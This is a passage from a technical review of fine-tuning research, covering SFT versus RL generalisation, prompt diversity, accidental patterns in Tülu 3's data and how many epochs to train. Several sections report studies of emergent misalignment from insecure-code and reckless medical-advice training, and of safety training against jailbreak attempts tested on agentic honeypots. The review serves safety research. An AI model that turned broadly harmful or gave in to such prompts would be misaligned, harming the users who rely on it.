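| New direction words, scenes shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits in place of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
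| Other cities in place of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse on every changed task and RL made it better, so Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT tends to memorise its training data while RL learns rules that generalise. RL's advantage varied a great deal, and with new card values RL added only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Part of that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. With the same training budget, the model improved on new card values by 6 points when it had ten attempts and by 0.5 when it had one.

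The RL runs also used a single rule, so a model that assumed face cards were worth 10 would have earned as much reward as one that read the instruction. RL's better results must therefore come from something other than a penalty for the shortcut, such as RL's tendency to keep the model closer to its starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT, the model kept using the training rule and did not recover on the new one. Some SFT was still necessary, because the original model's answers were so long and disorganised that every RL run without SFT failed.

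### Varied instructions in Sokoban and General Points

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure of SFT and asked whether the training method or the fixed prompts caused it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they used 3,981 pairs of a position and the correct next move. For General Points, they used 10,000 of the 800,000 examples from the earlier study. The models followed new instructions at first, but this ability declined rapidly as training went on.

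The test with "fake environments", which give new instructions but score answers by the old ones, had shown that the Sokoban models still used the training words. Llama likewise kept using the old card values in the card game. It solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the prompt made face cards worth 5, but its success rate was 68% when those cards were still scored as 10. Qwen, however, solved 23% of hands with the new value and only 1% in the fake environment, so reliance on the old card values cannot explain most of its errors.

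The researchers then removed the shortcut by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban example, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For the card game, they varied the face-card values, for instance making all three worth 8, or making them worth 7, 8 and 9. They also trained models on answers that included worked reasoning, with and without the varied instructions. The tables give success rates in per cent, first for Qwen and then for Llama.

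| Sokoban training | Same puzzle, same names | Letters as names | Numbers as names | Mixed symbols as names | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 |
| Answers only, varied names | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 53 / 47 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 |
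| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 74 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 34 / 18 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 |

| General Points training | Face cards worth 10 | All worth 5 | All worth 7 | All worth 12 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
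| Answers only, varied values | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 70 / 72 | 9 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 93 | 85 / 83 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| Worked reasoning, varied values | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 90 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 87 / 83 | 82 / 72 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

In Sokoban, training with varied names raised success on new names from zero to between 84% and 92%, even though the training names were words and the test names were letters, numbers and symbols. The training objective was still ordinary SFT, so the failure on new names without this variety was not inherent to SFT.

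The card game results are more mixed. Varied prompts helped a great deal when face cards were worth 5 or 7, numbers the model had already used in training. On the card values from Chu and colleagues' study (11, 12 and 13), varied prompts alone left success at 7% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, although Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures reported in that study. Values above 10 require unfamiliar arithmetic as well as attention to the instruction, and worked reasoning was what raised success on them.

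Varied names did not help with harder Sokoban puzzles either, and mostly made results slightly worse. They teach the model to look up what a move is called, but don't help it choose one. An answer-only example shows just the move, so the model must plan everything before writing the first word. It can also fit the data with a method that works only on small grids with one box. Worked reasoning shows the intermediate steps, and a model that writes out its steps can use more of them on a harder problem. Even so, the best SFT models solved only 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 29% of the five-card hands, compared with 37% of those hands for Llama's RL model.

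With worked reasoning, both models also handled new card values well when the training rule was fixed. The reasoning may have restated each card's value before using it, which would keep the model's attention on the prompt. In Sokoban, reasoning without varied names was much less reliable, and success with mixed symbols was only about 20%.

These results do not show that SFT is generally as good as RL. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, and they kept only its correct answers. The best SFT results therefore depend on RL. The RL models did not get varied instructions, and the RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of its training puzzles, so it was a weak comparison. The researchers also chose which checkpoints to report by average score on the test conditions, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high.

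They also tried keeping the model close to its starting weights instead of varying the prompts. With the strongest penalty on weight changes, Llama's success with numbers as move names reached 62%, but its success on the original puzzle fell to 77%. The same penalty almost prevented it from learning the card game. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also proposes changing the data, in this case by filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL.

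### More instructions or more examples

A dataset can grow by adding more examples of the same instruction or by adding new instructions. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) separated the two with a text-editing task. Each instruction was a replacement rule, such as "change *iss* to *art*", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 networks on a million examples in total, varied the number of rules those examples covered, and tested the models on new rules.

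Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded. Performance rose steeply between those points. In a version of the task where some rules did not apply to the text and the model had to leave it unchanged, about 400 rules were enough.

The researchers made some rules much more common than others, as they would be in real data. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules still performed well, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once the distribution became too uneven. The rarer rules then appeared so seldom that the model was in effect learning from too few rules.

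Training on many similar rules was not enough for models to generalise either. When all the rules involved strings with a strict pattern, such as "aaabbbccc", models failed on strings with looser patterns. Mixing several kinds of pattern helped only when the model saw enough rules, and models trained on 500 or fewer never generalised in this test. A developer who writes a thousand variants of one medical question may therefore gain less than they expect.

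These thresholds are unlikely to apply directly to a chat model. The small networks had to learn to follow a replacement rule, whereas a chat model can already follow many instructions and mainly needs to keep that ability. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) acknowledges that its artificial tasks may leave out factors such as knowledge from pretraining. It also found that adding more instructions helped more than adding examples of each.

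Zhang and colleagues found smaller but similar benefits in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 examples, replacing some coding tasks with general instructions. Its average score on coding tests was 64.2% with coding tasks alone, 67.1% with 2,000 general instructions and 64.5% with 5,000. Training on 75,000 coding tasks gave 66.4%, slightly less than the best mixture of 20,000. Adding general instructions helped up to a point, after which having fewer coding tasks began to cancel the benefit. The scores differ by only a few points, so the exact number of general instructions that works best is uncertain.

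Training on more varied prompts improved Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, most at following instructions about the form of an answer. When the researchers replaced half of a 20,000-example set of mathematics, coding and logic problems with more varied tasks, the model's average score across all tests rose from 39.1 to 44.9, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Using four times as much of the narrow data raised the average only to 41.7. The best mixture had 40,000 examples and scored 47.6, and larger mixtures scored no higher. These scores measure capability, but the ability to follow unfamiliar instructions also matters for a disposition that a system prompt can switch on or off.

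### Unused tools in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues tested how prompt diversity affects the training of a disposition. After some supervised training, they used RL to train the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 to respond well to harmful requests and attempts to get round its safety training. The requests already covered many topics, but most came in plain chats with a short system prompt or none.

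For some of the training, the researchers added tool descriptions and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but kept the user's message the same. Some of these prompts tried to present a situation where helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the training still differed considerably from the agentic honeypots. Adding these prompts to the simple chats made the model improve faster on the honeypots.

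The fixed-prompt shortcut may explain this result. If harmful requests come only in plain chats, "behave well in plain chats" fits the training data as well as "behave well". Adding tool descriptions makes the narrower rule fail on some examples, even if the model never uses the tools. A developer could add them to existing data with much less work than it takes to write and grade new agentic tasks.

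But the evidence for that explanation is limited. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misalignment substantial in their introduction, but describe the effect as small but significant in their detailed results. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible. The changes also made the training prompts look more like the honeypots and gave the model more persuasive reasons to do harm, so the improvement could have come from greater similarity or difficulty rather than greater variety. A comparison with prompts that varied just as much but contained no tools or difficult scenarios would help separate these causes.

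### Accidental patterns in large datasets

A large training set can contain many kinds of prompts but little variety in the prompts that teach each behaviour. Developers usually assemble this data from separate collections, such as one that teaches coding and another that teaches the model to correct false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* calls the result "chunky" because each collection, or chunk, has its own wording and format, which a model may learn to use as cues. The paper traced several misplaced habits to the training data of Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1. Ai2 released the roughly 940,000 examples it used for SFT.

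To find the source of a habit, the researchers had a language model describe ten features of each prompt and ten of each answer. They then searched for the training answers most similar to a faulty answer and counted the features their prompts shared. In one case, Tülu 3 wrote code in reply to a language question that used formal vocabulary. Of the 1,000 most similar training-answer features, 831 came from examples with highly formal prompts.

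| Feature of the prompt | Misplaced habit | Likely source in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody requested | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding collection |
| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics | Writes code it cannot run and invents the output | LaTeX in 23% of prompts in one mathematics collection, against 0.07% in the others, and code for a mathematics library in 65% of that collection's answers |
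| "When did this person invent that?" | Denies true inventions | About 250 examples that reject false inventions |
| Question about who made an AI model | Credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 examples about Tülu 3's own identity |

These correlations do not prove that the training data caused the habits, so the researchers also changed the prompts and the data. Adding LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning increased Tülu 3's use of the mathematics library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a collection that called for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while those of a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

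The experiment on inventions concerns a model's willingness to contradict a user. One of Tülu 3's collections contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject false premises and flatter users less. A few hundred of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the model also learned to deny true claims about who invented what. For example, it said Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

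The researchers trained new models with different numbers of false and true inventions. Removing false ones or adding true ones corrected much of the models' tendency to deny true inventions, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of false ones. When the researchers removed everything in the collection except the invention questions they were testing, the models denied true inventions even less often. The examples about other subjects had apparently made the models more inclined to contradict people in general.

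A simpler case shows how closely a model can follow the proportions in its data. More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's examples present a mathematics problem in two parts, and 93% of the answers to such problems include "I hope it is correct". When the researchers removed the phrase from every answer, the trained model never used it. When they left some answers unchanged, how often the model used the phrase depended on how many answers still contained it. Varying only some of the examples may therefore make an unwanted habit less frequent without eliminating it.

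The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 all learned the accidental patterns that the researchers measured. Later preference training and RL strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but did not reliably remove them.

When the researchers put other conversations before the question, the model denied fewer true inventions, even when those conversations were examples of rejecting an invention. The training examples were short single questions, so a longer prompt was less familiar. Longer prompts could also weaken a habit that the developer wants. If a model learns to admit doubt from single questions alone, it might do so less often after an hour of conversation.

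### Which variation matters for dispositions

The number of different prompts in a dataset matters less than whether irrelevant features vary independently of the behaviour. Suppose a developer wants a medical model to admit uncertainty in other settings, and chooses ten topics, ten formats and ten system prompts. If each topic always has its own format and system prompt, the dataset contains only ten combinations. The model can learn to admit doubt only about law in emails, or only about code when tools are present. Choosing the topic, format and system prompt at random for each example allows 1,000 combinations without adding examples. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they drew new names for the moves in every Sokoban puzzle.

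The prompts also have to vary in the feature that separates the wanted rule from the shortcut. A thousand rewordings of the medical questions would still be medical questions. New topics alone would not discourage constant hedging, just as more false inventions would not have taught Tülu 3 to accept true ones.

Evidence from puzzles may not carry over to behaviours such as admitting doubt, mainly because puzzle prompts include the rule the model should follow. In Sokoban, the prompt gives the name of each move, so changing the names changes the correct answer and the model has to use the instruction. A prompt about medication rarely includes an instruction to admit doubt, so the model has to infer when to do so from the training examples, and a developer may not know which features distinguish the cases. A program can also check the answer to a puzzle, but the right amount of caution is often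 a matter of judgement.

Varied prompts may also help less with dispositions than the puzzle experiments suggest. The puzzle models could already follow instructions such as "1 means up" before training, and they initially continued to do so. Varied prompts only had to preserve this ability. In an agentic task, an unethical shortcut may already be likely under the pretraining prior, so training would have to change the model's initial behaviour. This could partly explain why the effect in Anthropic's experiment was modest, though the experiments differ in too many ways to compare effect sizes directly.

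Varied prompts can also spread unwanted behaviour, as often happened when Riché and Warncke rephrased their inoculation prompts. Training answers that hedge too much would have a similar effect if they covered every topic and format, because the model would have no examples of when not to hedge.

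## Repeated training: when more epochs help and when they memorise

A developer who cannot collect more examples can train on the same ones for several epochs, or complete passes over the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that published recipes range from two epochs for the language model Olmo 3 to 15 for LIMO, which uses a small curated set of reasoning examples. Developers often report the number they used without testing others. The usual worry about extra epochs is that the model memorises its examples instead of learning a rule that carries over to new prompts, but researchers use "memorise" to mean at least three different things.

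### Three meanings of memorisation

In the strictest sense, a model has memorised its training text when it can reproduce it word for word. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured this in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* by giving fine-tuned models 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and letting them continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted the example as memorised if the next 20 tokens matched exactly.

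A model can predict its training answers almost perfectly without being able to reproduce them unaided. Kopiczko and colleagues measured token accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct, given the prompt and the reference answer so far. This is easier than writing the whole answer, because the model is given the correct text again after every mistake. If it predicts 98% of tokens correctly and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 20-token passage about two times in three and a 1,000-token answer almost never.

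A model can rely on surface cues without memorising particular examples. The Sokoban models that kept writing "up" and "down" after the prompt had renamed the moves could still solve new puzzles. To detect this reliance, a researcher has to change the cue and keep the rest of the task the same.

Only this last kind is by definition a failure on unfamiliar prompts. A model that can recite a training answer may still apply the rule behind it to a new question. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) even uses "factual memorisation" to mean learning a fact well enough to answer differently worded questions about it, which is a form of transfer.

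### Why validation loss can rise while behaviour improves

Developers often choose when to stop training by watching validation loss, the training penalty calculated on held-out examples similar to the training data. It typically falls at first and then rises. Because the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence in it, a few confident mistakes can outweigh an improvement everywhere else, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse overall.

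Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 held-out questions. After two epochs, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on 80 questions and 0.3 on the other 20, for an average loss of 0.42. After eight epochs, the probabilities are 0.99 on 85 questions and 0.01 on the other 15. The average loss has risen to 0.70, even though the model gets five more questions right.

Another reason is that the loss on an open-ended answer depends on the probability of one reference wording. A model that gives most of its probability to one way of expressing doubt will therefore have a high loss when the reference answer expresses it differently.

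Both effects could contribute to a result in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The researchers work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers. They trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks for one, two, four or eight epochs. In the models with 8 billion parameters, validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose steadily, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Scores from a judge built for each task held steady or rose through all eight epochs. However, the training answers had been revised repeatedly until they passed the same judge, so a model could score well just by imitating them closely. The scores also measure performance only on the trained tasks, so they are weak evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

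### What successive epochs may change

The gradient sum from earlier suggests an account of what happens from one pass to the next. In the medical example, thousands of training answers contain some admission of doubt, but a particular dosage may appear in only one. Each example's gradient then has a part $g$ that it shares with the others and a part $h$ of its own. Suppose that these individual parts are at right angles to $g$ and to one another, and that all $n$ examples start with the same probability $p$. One epoch then changes the log-odds by roughly

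$$\Delta s_{\text{trained}} \approx \eta(1-p)\left(n\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert h\rVert^2\right), \qquad \Delta s_{\text{new}} \approx \eta(1-p)\,n\lVert g\rVert^2$$

on a training prompt and on a new prompt that has only the shared part. Every example pushes the weights along $g$, but only one pushes them along its own $h$.

If $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is 0.01 and $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is 1, then with 1,000 examples the shared part contributes 10 and the individual part 1, so a new prompt receives 91% of the change. With 20 examples, the shared part contributes 0.2 and a new prompt receives 17%. The individual part grows with the number of passes over an example, regardless of how many other examples there are.

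As the model fits the shared features, the factor $1-p_i$ becomes small for typical examples but stays large for unusual ones, so more of the gradient comes from details of single examples. Later passes should therefore produce more memorisation and less transfer than earlier ones.

This account still needs testing, because real gradients do not divide so neatly and they change during training. Two studies of image models support its order of events. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image classifiers after 256 and 2,048 training steps. Accuracy on easy training examples was already 100% after 256 steps, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 75.1% to 95.6%, so the extra steps mostly helped the classifiers fit the hard examples. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two image-generating models produced nearly identical pictures until memorisation began, which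 suggests that both had been learning the same general structure. The number of copied training images then rose steadily.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also favours a small number of epochs, but for a different reason. Its analysis includes an error that accumulates as training changes the gradient overlaps. In practice, developers cannot use this theory to calculate the optimal stopping time.

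### Evidence for few epochs

FictionalQA tests how language models learn facts that could not have been in their pretraining data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma base models on batches in which about 5% of the examples were fiction and the rest ordinary web text.

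Loss on held-out documents about the same events fell with training loss at first, then rose. To measure verbatim recall, the researchers asked the models to complete the last 50 tokens of each training document. Recall started near zero and grew over repeated epochs. The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the events well before the strongest models could complete every document, even though the training data contained no questions.

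The fact sheets gave the worst results. Training loss on them fell almost to zero, but loss on held-out sheets hardly improved, and the models gained less on the multiple-choice questions than with any other training set. The training set had only about 66 sheets, so the models repeated them much faster than the documents, which were written in five styles of prose. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the poor result came from repetition and how much from the sheets' uniform wording.

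The gains on questions should also be interpreted with some caution, because the models improved almost as much on questions about events missing from their training data. They may have learned both facts about particular events and the sort of answer GPT-4o tends to invent.

The amount of web text in the batches mattered too. When fiction made up half or all of each batch, the researchers saw only verbatim memorisation, with no period of generalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning often uses only the target data, so the useful early period may be shorter there than in the main experiment.

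Slack and Al Moubayed studied conditions closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples of tasks such as summarisation, question answering and following instructions. Verbatim recall rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation loss or task performance reached its best. Without countermeasures, recall averaged 12% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 26% for the largest model.

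These models therefore do not strictly learn shared features first and memorise only afterwards. The two processes overlap, as the formula allows, because individual parts of the gradient act from the first pass. But task performance was still improving while verbatim recall rose, so recall threatened privacy before it indicated poor generalisation.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign by measuring how many short sequences of four to six tokens a model's continuation shared with the training text, regardless of order. Passages that the model was about to memorise usually had higher scores in the preceding epoch. Stopping training when the average score reached 20% roughly halved recall, but left task performance a substantial 7.8 points below its best on average. Penalising overconfidence on short sequences during training reduced recall further, to 5.5%, and left performance 5.0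 points below its best.

For a model that must handle new requests, damage to abilities outside the training data may matter more than recall. O'Neill and colleagues measured this damage with IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. The untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, and using LoRA did not prevent this. Each fine-tuned model also did worse than its untuned version on the other customers' tasks.

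New examples gave lower validation loss than repeated ones. Doubling the number of different examples from 5,000 to 10,000 and halving the epochs, which kept the total number of examples processed the same, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With 15,000 examples, two epochs still usually gave the lowest loss. These results support training for few epochs, although validation loss had already diverged from judged quality.

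### Many epochs on a few reasoning examples

Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition gave a large advantage. They trained three base models on worked solutions and answers in mathematics, coding and general conversation, often thousands of tokens long. They combined nine dataset sizes, from 200 to 51,200 examples, with 1 to 256 epochs, and limited each run to 51,200 updates. Each update used one example, so 32 epochs on 1,600 examples took as many updates as one epoch on 51,200.

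The table shows results at that limit. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is average accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the second is token accuracy on training examples.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 / 75.7 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 8.4 / 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 / 78.8 | 18.9 / 79.4 | 16.2 / 81.5 |
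| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 / 84.1 | 25.4 / 84.2 | 21.8 / 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 / 92.2 | 33.4 / 91.6 | 29.1 / 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 / 98.0 | 37.6 / 97.7 | 25.7 / 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 / 100 | 36.2 / 100 | 22.9 / 100 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 / 100 | 34.4 / 100 | 18.7 / 100 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 / 100 | 30.4 / 100 | 12.4 / 100 |

For Olmo3-7B, accuracy more than doubled and levelled off as the model learned to predict its training answers almost perfectly. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using training token accuracy to decide when to stop. That rule would have led to stopping Qwen3-4B's training too late, since the model did best at eight epochs and lost more than half of its accuracy by 128. Runs with more epochs used fewer examples, so the decline may come from having only 400 examples rather than from the extra passes.

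Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs. After sixteen epochs, prediction was near-perfect with either 200 or 3,200 examples, which fits the idea that the part of the gradient specific to each example grows with each epoch, regardless of dataset size. Validation loss rose substantially over the same range, while benchmark accuracy improved.

Much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch on 51,200 examples, compared with 89% after 32 epochs on the smaller set. An unfinished answer usually contains no final result and counts as wrong. In a separate breakdown of the GPQA results, the model's overall accuracy rose from 13% after one epoch to 40% after 16. Its accuracy on the answers it finished changed little, from 43% after one epoch to 46% after four and 41% after 16.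 The models may have finished mainly easy questions at first, so their reasoning could have improved somewhat without raising this second measure. Still, on this test, the rise in finished answers is large enough to account for the whole gain.

Another experiment suggests that the models were learning a procedure more than the content of the solutions. Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained only on solutions with wrong final answers as when trained only on correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40% on the 2024 mathematics competition when trained on wrong solutions and 37% when trained on correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have compensated for their errors.

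The simple account of successive epochs does not explain why repetition taught this procedure better than fresh examples. One epoch on 51,200 examples contains as many answer endings as 32 epochs on 1,600, so it should reinforce the shared features at least as strongly. Kopiczko and colleagues call the cause an open problem. They suggest that repetition makes the model more confident in abilities it already had, and they found that its predictions became less spread out with more epochs.

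That confidence may be especially useful for long answers. To use invented numbers, a model with a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token would complete a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time, while one with a 0.01% chance would complete it 61% of the time. Fresh examples keep showing the model different ways to continue a solution, whereas repeated ones let it become nearly certain about a few. This would explain both the better completion rate and the rising validation loss, but nobody has tested it directly.

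Repetition also caused less forgetting than fresh data in this study. At equal numbers of updates, repeated passes over 200 examples lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, less than single passes over larger datasets did. One likely reason is that gradients shrink once the model has fitted all 200 examples, so later updates hardly change the weights. This result does not contradict the loss of instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues observed. MMLU measures knowledge through the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, and a model can retain that knowledge while becoming less likely to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

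### Dispositions at different points in training

There is little direct evidence on how repeated training affects dispositions. The closest studies track harmful behaviour during training, but most vary the length of training without separating the effect of new examples from that of repeated ones.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned models on 5,400 insecure-code examples for a single epoch, saving checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 training steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the coding behaviour the model had learned. To track broad misalignment separately, they scored its completions of 240 unrelated sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend. They then looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code.

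In five of the seven training runs that eventually produced broad misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of its final coding behaviour before misalignment became detectable. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs reached that level by step 8. One Qwen3-235B run had learned only 75% at its last checkpoint before detectable misalignment. A checkpoint with no significant difference in misalignment may still have changed. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved like the one trained on secure code.

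Training on reckless medical advice left no such gap. On average, broad misalignment appeared when the models had made 39% of their progress on the medical task, and in no run was it possible to avoid it while keeping 90% of that progress. The test sentences included questions about harm and safety, which are much closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code.

Even with code, behaviours closer to the training data changed sooner. The decline in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, followed progress on the coding task fairly closely (mean correlation 0.62), while the correlation for the broader sentences was 0.07.

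*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* attributes late misalignment to training that continues after the model has mastered the task. Alternatively, training may make harmful answers more likely from the start, but they are initially too rare on distant prompts for the early effect to show. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a more gradual relationship in most of its experiments, with misalignment on unrelated questions rising roughly logarithmically as loss on the trained subject fell. At a given loss, the learning schedule had little effect.

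Two studies trained for more than one epoch. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricted changes to selected internal features, which prevented misalignment for one epoch, but it eventually returned with more epochs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a set of directions from the activations during training, and misalignment stayed close to zero after a second epoch. Without the removal, the rate after two epochs was 25.3%. A control in the standard set-up, with randomly chosen directions removed, had a rate of 27.5%, so the second epoch does not seem to have made misalignment much more common.

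These results do not settle how repetition affects desirable traits such as honesty or appropriate refusal. They can also depend on small details of the experiments, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A direct test would be to train copies of a model to admit doubt, using the same number of updates but different numbers of epochs, and then measure the behaviour on medical, legal and agentic prompts.

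### Why the best number of epochs varies

The results may conflict because the model has to learn different things in each case. Ending a long solution is the same procedure in nearly every example, and the model must do it very reliably, so greater confidence helps even if the model also memorises particular solutions. The model has to be able to recall a fact in many wordings, so repeating one wording may teach that wording faster than the fact.

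Extra epochs may help with some dispositions and harm others. If a model already refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, greater confidence could make it refuse consistently. Admitting doubt is different because the right response depends on whether the model knows the answer. Extra epochs might make a model that hedges usefully start hedging on every question, especially if the training set contains few confident answers. These predictions follow from how confidence grows with repetition, but the studies above do not test them.

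The number of epochs also means little without the size of the dataset. Eight passes over 200 examples give 1,600 example passes, while two passes over 50,000 give 100,000. The material between repeats can matter a lot too. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on 0.8 billion tokens of repeated mathematics text, mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 epochs when each pass included 0.05 billion tokens of web text, and after about 175 epochs when it included 0.8 billion. Even the smaller amount gave much better results than none. Mixing other data into fine-tuning might similarly make repetition safer, but these epoch counts will not carry over to a large pretrained model.

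The learning rate determines how far each pass moves the weights. O'Neill and colleagues compared an eight-epoch run at a constant rate with a run whose rate gradually fell. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the falling one. This was a single comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Some of the damage attributed to extra epochs may therefore come from large updates late in training.

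The evidence on model size is mixed. Slack and Al Moubayed found more verbatim recall in larger models, but Kopiczko and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B reached near-perfect token accuracy in fewer epochs than Qwen3-8B. The smaller model's learning rate was 50% higher, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing when to stop

No fixed number of epochs suits every case, so a practical way to choose is to compare stopping points on held-out prompts of a different kind from the training data. For the medical model, these could be legal questions and coding tasks. They should include some questions the model can answer correctly, so that unnecessary doubt lowers its score. The figures below are invented.

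| Epochs | Validation loss | Admits doubt when wrong, new medical questions | Admits doubt when wrong, legal questions | Professes doubt when right, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 45% | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 62% | 36% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 70% | 43% | 9% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 74% | 35% | 21% |

A developer would choose two epochs based on validation loss, eight based on the medical questions and four based on the legal questions. With the legal questions, the developer would still have to decide whether the extra admissions of doubt are worth the small rise in needless ones. Once the legal questions have been used to choose the model, they are no longer an untouched test, so a fair estimate of transfer needs another set, preferably on a third subject.

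Small differences between stopping points may be noise. With 200 prompts and a true rate of 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap between 36% and 43% would not be conclusive. The learning-rate schedule can also distort the comparison. Four epochs into an eight-epoch run, the learning rate is still fairly high, whereas a four-epoch run has already lowered it by that point. Kopiczko et al. and O'Neill et al. both avoided this problem by training a separate model, with its own complete schedule, for each number of epochs.

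## What the training signal teaches: reasons, documents and rewards

Fine-tuning the same model on the same prompts for the same number of epochs can produce very different transfer, depending on what the answers or rewards teach. An answer that only rejects a harmful option fits many rules, including "do not sabotage rival AIs", and explaining why the option is wrong reduces the number of rules that fit. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published experiments that changed what the answers or rewards conveyed while keeping the prompts much the same.

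### Refusals with and without reasons

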